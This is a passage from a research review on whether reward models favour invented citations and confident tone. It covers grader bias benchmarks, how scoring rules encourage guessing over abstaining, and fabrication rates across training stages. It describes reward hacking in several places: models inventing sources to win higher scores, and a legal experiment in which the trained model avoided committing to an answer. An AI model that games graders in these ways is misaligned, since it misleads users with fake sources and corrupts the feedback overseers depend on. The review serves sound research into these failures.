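RewardHackBench has no medical pairs, so its results can't show how often a reward model would prefer an invented clinical trial to a sound medical answer. The weakness should carry over to medicine, because a model that can't look up a legal case can't look up a trial either. But the rates could differ considerably. Reward models may have been trained on different amounts of medical and legal writing, and medical answers often name a guideline or "recent studies" without a full reference, which leaves fewer details that a model could recognise as false.

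*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests medical process reward models, which score each step of an argument instead of the finished answer. Med-PRM-Reward, one such model trained for medicine, had an overall accuracy of only 53% to 55%, which suggests that judging medical reasoning is hard even for a specialised reward model. The benchmark doesn't measure whether adding an invented study would raise an answer's score.

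## Is it the citation, the number of citations or the confident tone that earns the score?

An invented court case gives an answer a source, more length, precise-looking detail and a more confident tone. Any of these could explain why some reward models in RewardHackBench scored answers with invented cases above the reference answers. Researchers have to vary them separately to find out which one matters.

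Confident wording seems to affect scalar reward models' scores more than a citation does. In the main test, moving invented authority from the better answer to the worse one reversed about 8% of the models' correct verdicts, while moving assertive wording reversed about 18%. The number of citations is the least tested of the three, and the best evidence on it comes from a simple scorer based only on citations rather than a real reward model.

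### Adding a fake reference

The basic method is to have a grader compare two answers, then add an invented reference to the worse one and have the grader compare them again. The reference doesn't make the worse answer any better, so if the grader now picks that answer, the reference probably caused the change.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this method in a framework called CALM, which covers twelve biases in generative judges. In one example, two answers to a vector problem both reach the correct result, 11, but one explains the method better. A language model then makes up a book and cites it in the weaker answer.

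A generative judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice, so Ye and colleagues also had each judge repeat its comparisons with nothing changed. ChatGPT gave the same verdict in 91% of these plain repeats but in 66% of comparisons when a fake citation was added. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 86% and 85%, so the citation made almost no difference. The drops for the other four judges fell between these two. Fake web addresses swayed the judges less than fake quotations or books did.

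Ye and colleagues also found that biases had more effect on pairs drawn from preference datasets than on pairs about maths and science. They suggest this may be because the answers in the preference pairs were closer in quality. If a reward model adds half a point for any citation, for example, adding one to only the weaker answer reverses the verdict when the better answer would otherwise lead by 0.3 points, but not when it would lead by two. The share of reversed verdicts therefore depends on how close the answers in each pair are, as well as on the size of the bonus.

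### Separating bias from error

CALM counts changed verdicts without checking whether the first verdict was right. Zhou and colleagues argue that this mixes up bias, where something irrelevant such as tone sways the grader, with error, where the grader misjudges quality. In one of their examples of error, an answer gives the square root of 36 as 7 and explains that 7 times 7 is 36. A grader that prefers this answer has failed at arithmetic rather than been swayed by style.

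Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, therefore counts only the pairs that a grader ranks correctly before the change:

bias rate = correct verdicts that become wrong / all verdicts that were correct at first

For example, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2-Qwen3 reward model ranked about 311 of the 380 original authority pairs correctly. After the rewrite, it ranked about 11 of those 311 wrongly, a rate of 3.5%. The rate excludes pairs it had ranked wrongly before the rewrite.

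JudgeBiasBench filters out errors about the answer but not about the source. If a grader ranks the original pair correctly and then mistakes the invented reference for a real one, the benchmark still records the changed verdict as authority bias.

To build the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs of answers for each type of bias from HelpSteer3-Preference, the dataset of human choices. For the authority test, Gemini 2.0 Flash added invented authority to the worse answer and weakened or removed any authority in the better one. For the assertiveness test, it did the same with confident wording. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the rewritten answers, and kept only the pairs in which it still preferred the answer humans had originally chosen. This left 380 authority pairs and 351 assertiveness pairs.

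Two PhD students checked a small sample by hand. All 12 authority pairs contained the intended cue and kept the right order of quality, as did nearly all of the 16 assertiveness pairs. The filter removes pairs in which the rewrite accidentally improved the worse answer, but it also removes pairs in which the cue fooled Gemini. The remaining pairs are probably easier than the original 500, so the bias rates may be too low.

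### What moved the reward models

Zhou and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models, seven general-purpose language models with a grading prompt, and four language models fine-tuned to judge.

| Grader | Type | Authority bias rate | Assertiveness bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | Scalar | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct RM | Scalar | 6.3% | 20.7% |
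| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | Scalar | 6.6% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.1 Tulu-3 8B RM | Scalar | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Base RM | Scalar | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| GRM-Llama3 8B | Scalar | 12.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Prompted | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 12.9% | 17.7% |
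| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompted | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Fine-tuned judge | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| JudgeLM 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned judge | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Fine-tuned judge | 62.5% | 68.4% |

Every scalar model was more sensitive to assertiveness than to authority, which had the lowest average rate of the nine biases that Zhou and colleagues could test on these models. The average was 36% for attractive formatting, 25% for length and 19% for added specific details, such as figures and technical terms. A legal citation is made of such details, so an invented case might gain more from looking precise than from looking authoritative.

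The two Skywork-V2 models did much better on assertiveness than the older Skywork model of the same size. Zhou and colleagues credit larger and better-filtered preference data. This agrees with the RewardHackBench results, where two models of equal size and origin behaved very differently.

Writing out a judgment didn't reliably help. The best prompted judges were about as resistant as the best scalar models, but the four fine-tuned judges averaged 39% for authority and 46% for assertiveness. These four are fairly small, but the scalar models of similar size did far better.

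Some of the lower rates may be mostly noise. A rewrite changes many words, which can turn a wrong verdict right as well as a right one wrong. Over all nine biases, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 lost 288 correct verdicts but gained 243, so the cues had little net effect on it. GRM-Llama3 lost 552 and gained only 220, so the cues clearly made it less accurate.

A cue can also change the scores without changing which answer ranks higher. The better answer's average lead shrank in all seven scalar models, and in GRM-Llama3 it fell from 3.77 points to 2.06. These averages cover all nine biases, so they don't show how much a citation alone changes the score. Still, a low bias rate is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can respond to a smaller lead even when the ranking stays the same.

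JudgeBiasBench's authority bias rate of 8% is compatible with RewardHackBench, where seven models got 32% of the citation-inflation training pairs wrong, because the two tests use very different pairs. In JudgeBiasBench, one answer was already better for other reasons, and the reward model had already scored it higher. In RewardHackBench, the flawed answer is a close copy of the reference answer, so even a small bonus for citations can decide which scores higher. RewardHackBench is more relevant to training because chatbots in training produce many similar answers to the same question.

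### Sounding sure or not sounding unsure

JudgeBiasBench rewrites both answers, so it can't show whether the worse answer gained by sounding sure or the better answer lost by sounding less sure. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* gives some indication. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengthening words such as "undoubtedly" 0.82, and statements with hedges such as "perhaps" the −1.86 reported earlier. Emphasis therefore lowered the score, though less than hedging did.

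*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on identical answers with different numerical confidence scores appended. The models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. Differences in content can't explain this preference, since the answers were identical. But the test compared high confidence with low, so a penalty for admitting doubt could produce the whole effect.

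*One Bias After Another* gives a sensible ranking for an unbiased reward model: correct plain answers first, then correct hedged ones, wrong hedged ones, and wrong plain ones. All the reward models in that study tended to score wrong plain answers above wrong hedged ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) rightly says that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, but the evidence fits a penalty for hedging better than a bonus for emphasis.

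Some tests change tone and citations together. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the authority test adds fake citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and makes the correct answer sound casual or hedged. A grader that changes its verdict could be reacting to any of these changes.

### True claims with fake citations

The tests so far attach the fake citation to the worse answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, also attach fake citations to true claims. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, combines 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine with both real and invented citations, and includes each claim without a citation for comparison.

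Seven language models responded to the claims, and another model, which had the correct label for each claim, marked whether each response contained a hallucination. The seven models were answering rather than grading, so the results are only indirect evidence about graders. They are most relevant to prompted judges, which are the same kind of model as those seven.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | False claim, no citation |
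|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

*Share of responses containing a hallucination.*

Hallucinations increased in all seven models when a true claim came with an invented citation. Khurana and colleagues call this the worst condition for every model, but in their own figures, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek did worse on false claims with no citation.

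When true claims were paired with real citations, hallucinations increased in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 percentage points in GPT 5.4 mini. So a citation can increase hallucinations even when the source exists. The general-knowledge claims complicate this result, because their "real" citations came from other fields and didn't match the claims.

When a false claim came with an invented citation, hallucinations fell by between 6.5 and 13.9 points in Llama, Claude and GPT. They rose by up to 4.6 points in Phi-4 and the two Gemma models, and barely changed in DeepSeek.

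**False claim, real citation.** Khurana and colleagues chart these results beside those for invented citations and sort the models into the same groups.

Khurana and colleagues interpret the errors on true claims as a response to "authority pressure". This explanation is strange, because a citation attached to a true claim should push a model that defers to authority towards the correct answer. Llama, Claude and GPT had the largest increases in errors on true claims but made fewer errors on false ones, so they seem to have rejected more claims of both kinds once a dubious citation appeared. Phi-4 and the Gemma models made more errors on both kinds of claim, which a general shift towards accepting or rejecting claims does not explain.

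The legal results also suggest that mismatched sources cause some of the hallucinations. DeepSeek hallucinated in 7% of responses when legal claims came with legal citations, and in 36% when the citations came from other fields. Citations otherwise affected legal claims the least and general-knowledge claims the most.

The prestige of the invented source made no consistent difference. A made-up article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. However, prestige can matter when a model chooses between sources. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that raising the apparent authority of one paper changed 21.7% of models' recommendations, and 68% of those changes favoured the more authoritative paper. This is closer to what a grader does when it compares two answers with different sources.

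### Counting citations

Naboulsi built a deliberately naive scorer to see which answers would score highest if a grader used only the surface features of citations. It uses four features: the number of citations, how well they follow a standard format, how plausible the author names look, and how plausible the publication venues look. It has no information about whether the cited sources exist.

The scorer was trained on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 family of language models, half of them from post-trained models. Naboulsi then tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from a different family, OLMo 2. Each pair had one answer from the base model, which has had no post-training, and one from the finished chatbot. The scorer rated the chatbot's answer higher in 86% of pairs.

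The chatbot also cited more, averaging 1.31 citations per answer against 0.09 for the base model. To control for this, Naboulsi first kept only the pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one. The preference fell only to 79%, but this control still includes pairs where one answer has one citation and the other has none, which is the most common difference in the data.

He then kept only the 904 pairs with exactly equal counts, and the preference nearly vanished, at 51.6%. The scorer gave both answers the same score in 856 of these pairs, and each tie counts as half a win.

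Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewards the number of citations and that plausible formatting adds almost nothing. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is weaker because formatting had little chance to matter. Base models rarely cite, so most of the equal pairs probably had no citations in either answer. In the 48 pairs that weren't ties, the scorer rated the chatbot's answer higher 38 times (79%). The sample is small, but good formatting may have helped in the few pairs where it could.

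The scorer is also weak evidence of how real reward models weigh citations. It has only four hand-made features, so it can't respond to the question, the argument or the tone. It was trained to distinguish post-trained answers from base ones, not to predict human preferences, and it learned to count citations because post-trained models cite more. A reward model trained on votes like those in Search Arena might also learn to reward citation count, since voters there favoured answers with more citations, but it would have thousands of other features to weigh against the count.

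None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take one sound answer and make versions with one, three and five invented references. Each version would need a hedged copy and a copy without citations, padded with plain text to the same length. Scoring them all with real reward models would show how much the first citation, each additional one and the tone separately affect the score.

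## Does training on such scores make models invent more citations?

Post-trained chatbots invent far more citations than base models, which have had no post-training. It is still unclear whether reward models cause the increase. Experiments that change the reward show that the way answers are scored can make a language model guess much more, or much less, on factual questions. The evidence on citations is more limited. It comes mainly from a large study that compares models at successive stages of training without changing the reward, and a small experiment that changes the reward but uses a formula instead of a reward model.

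### Ignorance or incentive?

The simplest explanation for an invented citation is that the model doesn't know a real one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why a model should produce false facts even if its training text contains no errors. A base model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. It learns spelling well because the same patterns recur constantly, but it can't use patterns to work out the birthday of someone the data mention only once. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the share of such facts a well-calibrated base model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

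The format of a legal citation recurs in millions of documents, but the volume and page number of a minor case are arbitrary. A model can therefore learn to write a convincing citation long before it learns which cases exist.

The other explanation is that the scoring rewards invented citations. Naboulsi calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. Both explanations can apply to the same citation, since a model can lack the knowledge to cite correctly and also have an incentive to invent a source rather than admit that it has none. But they suggest different remedies. More knowledge or a search tool would address the ignorance, but would help less if the scoring still favoured an answer with a fake source over an honest admission.

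### Why grading can favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and abstaining still earns nothing, the average score for a guess is:

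p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and a blank earns zero, a student whose chance of being right is *p* gains on average by answering only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, a student should answer only when more than 75% sure. A student who is 50% sure would lose a point on average by guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers against a rubric, which the researchers think may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Benchmarks matter even when nobody trains on them directly, because developers use the results to choose between models and training methods.

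*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the researchers told the models how they would score errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

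As a simple remedy, they also had four leading models answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four, but it reduced correct answers too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

This argument applies to graders that know the right answer. A reward model that can't check sources could create a stronger incentive to guess. Suppose a citation earns one point and a guessed citation has a 5% chance of being real. A grader that checks sources would give the guess 0.05 points on average, while one that doesn't would give it the full point every time, even if no real source existed.

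But the incentive is only as large as the bonus the reward model gives, and the RewardHackBench results suggest that the bonus varies a great deal between models. Kalai and colleagues also point out that training on human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Changing the reward changes how much models guess

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the incentive directly by training the same two language models with different rewards. They trained the models on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

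The two-way reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The three-way reward gave 0 for abstaining instead. The training method samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one answer is "I don't know" and another is wrong, the two-way reward gives both −1, so training favours neither. The three-way reward gives them 0 and −1, so training favours the abstention.

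The table shows average results when the models had no search results to draw on. The remaining answers were abstentions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 24.8% | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 62.5% | 21.8% |
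| Two-way reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 70.6% | 28.6% |
| Three-way reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 12.9% | 18.6% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. Correct answers became more common, but wrong answers also increased, by 9 to 10 percentage points. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by well over half and lowered accuracy by one to four points. The models and training questions were the same, so the reward must explain the difference.

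A smaller test, using Llama with search results on CRAG, varied only the reward for abstaining. With a half-point penalty for abstaining, 26.9% of answers were wrong. The share fell to 19.4% with no penalty or reward, and to 15.8% with a half-point reward.

RLHF is the closest of these methods to training on a preference-trained reward model, and it had little effect on wrong answers, which rose by 4.7 points in Llama and 1.1 in Qwen. When the models had search results, they gave slightly fewer wrong answers after RLHF than before. The largest increase in wrong answers came from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. It trains a model to reproduce the right answer to every question, including those it can't answer from its own knowledge, and Wei and colleagues argue that this teaches it to answer even when unsure.

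Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often and reduce its accuracy. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B with full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by a little under 15% of its previous level. *KARL* (2026) warns that a fixed three-way reward can make a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovers.

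These results show that rewards can change how often a model guesses. But Wei and colleagues measured factual answers rather than citations, and their two-way and three-way rewards relied on a grader that could recognise a correct answer, which a reward model can't do when it scores an unfamiliar case name.

### Fabrication at each stage of training

Naboulsi's study examines citations themselves in the most detail. He wrote 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each domain, 100 questions are about well-known sources and 100 are about obscure ones (cited 2 to 49 times). The other 100 are about sources that don't exist, so any citation a model gives in reply has to be wrong.

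The open models were Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and OLMo 2 at 13 billion. Each had four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation, and the final release. Direct preference optimisation adjusts a language model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In the Tülu models, the final stage is reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify.

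All twelve checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation, so an answer that cited nothing counted as not fabricated. No misgrounded citations were found, so the study covers only invented sources.

On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The next table compares all four stages, with odds ratios in the last column. For example, an odds ratio of 10 would raise a 5% rate to about 34%, and one of 17 would raise it to about 47%.

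| Stage | Answers with any citation | Citations per answer | Odds of fabrication relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 0.20 | 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 0.85 | 10.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 80% | 1.36 | 17.1 |
| Final release | 80% | 1.37 | 17.0 |

Base models rarely cite anything, so their low rate of invented citations doesn't show that they are careful. Much of the increase therefore comes from models learning to cite at all. A grader that rewarded citations would encourage this, and the simple scorer that Naboulsi trained on surface features did give higher scores to answers that cited more. But a fine-tuning dataset full of well-referenced answers could teach the same habit without any grader.

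### What a request for sources does

Naboulsi used four prompts to vary the instructions without changing the model. One contained only the question. Another added a request for at least two academic citations. A third included an instruction that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the last asked for a long, thorough answer but didn't mention sources.

Asking for citations raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, mostly because those models stopped citing. The gap between the two kinds of model widened by 48 percentage points overall, and by more than 40 points in each of the three domains.

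A request for citations might lead to longer answers, which have more room for sources, but asking for length alone produced less fabrication. In post-trained models, the fabrication rate was about 45% with the prompt for a long answer and 74% with the citation prompt, a difference of 28 points (95% interval 26 to 31). This difference includes a correction for invented citations that the automated checker had first accepted as real. Without the correction, it is 12.6 points, still well above zero.

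Part of the effect arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. If each citation has a 50% chance of being invented, an answer with one citation has a 50% chance of containing a fake, and an answer with two has a 75% chance. The citation prompt raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the odds ratio between base and post-trained models fell from about 102 to 9.5. He warns against treating the adjusted figure as the "true" effect, because producing more citations is one of the ways the prompt works.

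### The case against the reward explanation

Fabrication rose steeply over the course of training for all three kinds of question, contrary to the main prediction Naboulsi had published before running the models. He had expected the steepest rise for obscure sources. He reasoned that a model can't recall an obscure source any better than a non-existent one, so a difference between them would point to incentives rather than ignorance. The increase in the odds of fabrication per stage was 1.09 times as large for obscure sources as for well-known ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21.

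The original study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi later raised this to 83% by adding the Llama 3.1 70B Instruct checkpoint and the base and chat checkpoints of Qwen2.5 72B. With these included, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, so the rise for obscure sources was, if anything, a little less steep.

This is good evidence against the specific pattern he predicted, but weaker evidence against the general idea that scoring rewards fabrication. A grader that rewards every citation creates the same incentive on every kind of question, and a model that doesn't recognise a source has little basis for distinguishing an obscure source from a fictional one. But if a reward explanation is compatible with a rise on every kind of question, the rise does little to support it over the alternatives.

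A more serious problem is that about four-fifths of the total rise, on the logarithmic scale the statistical model uses, had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. This stage trains the language model to imitate example answers, and no reward model scores its output. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with factual questions, where supervised fine-tuning increased wrong answers far more than RLHF did. Scores could still have an indirect influence if developers used a reward model to select the examples, but Naboulsi's comparison can't show whether that happened.

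Preference optimisation came next and raised the odds of fabrication by a further factor of about 1.7. This step is the most relevant to raters' choices, and one would expect such an increase if raters preferred cited answers. The final stage, which rewarded the Tülu models for verifiable answers, made no further difference.

A third objection is that post-trained models may just be following instructions. A model trained to do what users ask will supply two citations when asked for two, whether or not it knows any. The prompt for a long answer doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't ask for sources. The objection fits well with the results from the prompt that allowed uncertainty, where only 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% under the plain prompt. Most of that drop must come from post-trained models, since base models seldom cite. Post-trained models evidently cite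 less when told to be careful, as well as more when told to cite.

Instruction-following and reward are hard to separate completely, because raters reward models for following instructions. A rater who asked for two sources and doesn't check them will probably prefer an answer with two. Naboulsi accepts that his design can't distinguish between a model simply following instructions and one that has learned what scores well, and that telling them apart would require changing the reward during training.

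One of the added models also fits poorly with the reward explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B gave an invented citation in 48% of answers to the plain prompt and in 72% when asked for sources, much like a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's developers may have included chatbot-style text in its initial training, in which case "base" is a misleading label. Either way, a model can fabricate citations at a high rate without the post-training stages he studied. With all fifteen checkpoints included, asking for citations still raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 35% to 75%, but no longer clearly lowered the rate in base models.

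Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain invented citations either. In a separate experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B as it processed its own citations. Given one real and one invented citation from questions it had not seen, the classifier would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The model therefore contains some information that separates real citations from invented ones, and better training might teach it to hold back more of the invented ones. However, the test used a compressed copy of the model, and it doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake.

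### Paying a model to cite

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did change the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, using this score:

score = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

The formula measures each feature relative to the original model's average and caps it. It gives no credit for a correct answer. The researchers then tested the model on 320 new questions.

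| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal jargon terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers ending in a clear "yes" or "no" | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Citations became about eleven times as common. Accuracy fell sharply because the model mostly stopped giving a final answer, and the researchers counted missing answers as incorrect. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but this is based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test during training, accuracy among the questions it answered fell from 54% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five.

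Sahoo and Shenk call this the "Saul Goodman effect", after a fictional lawyer, and argue that avoiding a commitment is the best strategy under their formula. They also acknowledge that the length limit may have cut off the answers. Each response had a limit of 256 tokens, the instructions put the answer on the last line, and the formula rewarded more words than would fit. Average length rose to 250 tokens in the second half of training. The cutoff seems likelier to be the main cause, because adding "Answer: Yes" to a response would slightly increase its length and so its score. The formula therefore discourages an answer only when space is short. Running the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question.

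The experiment's citation count is also weaker evidence about invented citations than it seems. The researchers extracted 12 case names, 8 of them distinct, from the trained model's answers to 84 questions. All 12 passed an automatic check, but for a bare case name the check requires only that each party's name have at least three letters, and nobody looked the cases up in a database.

Some of the names look suspicious. "Boxx v. Long" appears five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court case. But the extraction program kept only one word of each party's name, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably short for the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*. The audit shows that a fake case could easily pass the check, but not how many of these cases were fake.

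An earlier abstract by Sahoo and Shenk stated that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were implausible hallucinations, but their later paper rejects that interpretation. The figure is 1 minus the model's average plausibility score after training, which was 0.107. That average is low mostly because an answer with no citation that the program could recognise scores zero.

The experiment shows that a model will produce more citations if it is rewarded for them, even when they do nothing to help it answer. It doesn't show that preference-trained reward models reward citations in this way, because the researchers chose the reward's features and their weights by hand. A real reward model would probably give a low score to a legal answer that never reached a conclusion. The study also used only one language model and one training run.

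Training can reward citations without rewarding invented ones. Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a similar reward for training research assistants. Part of it is the share of an answer's distinct citations that match an entry in a store of source passages. If three out of four citations match, that part of the score is 0.75, and adding an invented fifth lowers it to 0.60. A language model also judges whether the cited passages support each claim, giving full credit for full support, half for partial support and none otherwise.

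## Do reasoning, reference answers and source passages make a better legal grader?

Developers can try to improve a grader that judges legal claims from memory by letting it reason at length before its verdict, or by giving it a reference answer or passages from the relevant law. Reference answers help most reliably, adding three to eight percentage points for the five language models in the main test. Longer reasoning adds about a point or nothing. Passages do little for graders not trained to use them, and the large gains after training are hard to interpret.

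Most of this evidence comes from two unrelated benchmarks that are both called LegalRewardBench. One, published by Huang and colleagues in October 2026, covers Chinese legal tasks and tests reasoning and reference answers. The other, published by Franzone and colleagues in September 2026, covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and includes retrieved passages with every question. Their scores can't be compared because the languages, the tasks and the rules for which answer is better all differ.

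### Chinese legal tasks

Huang and colleagues collected legal questions with known answers and had about 30 language models answer them. Annotators with legal training wrote a marking rubric for each question, based on the reference answer. The researchers used fixed rules to score answers that a program could check, such as predicted prison sentences, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the rest against the rubrics. They then paired high-scoring answers with clearly lower-scoring ones, and five master's students in law checked the pairs. The benchmark includes only the 1,331 pairs where the student agreed with the automatic score.

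One question asks for the text of Article 22 of China's Family Education Promotion Law. The better answer quotes the article, which tells parents to balance study with rest and to prevent internet addiction. The worse answer gives a longer, equally official-sounding list of other parental duties. That error is close to a misgrounded citation, because the law is real but those duties aren't in Article 22.

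The table shows some of the results.

| Grader | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron 8B | Fine-tuned judge | 78.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted | 75.7% |
| LegalOne 8B | Prompted, specialised in law | 74.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | Scalar | 71.4% |
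| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B | Scalar | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct RM | Scalar | 68.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | Scalar | 67.0% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | Scalar | 62.6% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general-purpose models are the most robust legal graders, but the best of these are almost certainly far larger than any of the fine-tuned models. Among the three 8-billion-parameter graders built on Qwen3, the scalar model and the fine-tuned judge both did better than the ordinary prompted model. The results therefore don't show that returning a single number makes a grader worse.

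The underlying language model seems to matter more. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 8B did well on general tests but scored seven points below the Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3. Qwen3 comes from a Chinese company and probably covers more Chinese law. But legal knowledge isn't enough by itself. LegalOne got 83.5% of the knowledge pairs right but only 54.8% of the writing pairs, not far above guessing.

The better answers are also about a third longer on average than the worse ones, so a preference for length may have raised some scores.

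### Comparing graders with people

Huang and colleagues had people judge 5% of the pairs again without seeing the earlier labels. Two people agreed 79% of the time, and people agreed with the automatic scores 80% of the time. People could call a tie, but the graders had to choose. Without the ties, agreement was 84% between two people and 86% between people and the automatic scores, so Claude matched the benchmark's labels about as often as a person did.

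This doesn't mean Claude judges as well as an experienced lawyer. The check covered only about 67 pairs, and the benchmark leaves out every pair where the student and the automatic score disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. With this much human disagreement, a gap of a point or two between the best graders is weak evidence that one is better.

### Adding the reference answer

Huang and colleagues then gave five of the prompted graders the reference answer as well.

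| Grader | All tasks: without | With reference | Writing: without | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

Every grader improved overall. With a reference answer, Qwen3 14B did nearly as well as Claude did without one.

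An exam question about an unpaid fine suggests why. In the reference answer, the authority adds 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the fine itself. The better response gives this rate and the cap, while the worse one sets out three neat steps but describes the rate only as "a specified proportion". A grader without this information could easily prefer the neater response, but one with the reference answer can detect what is missing.

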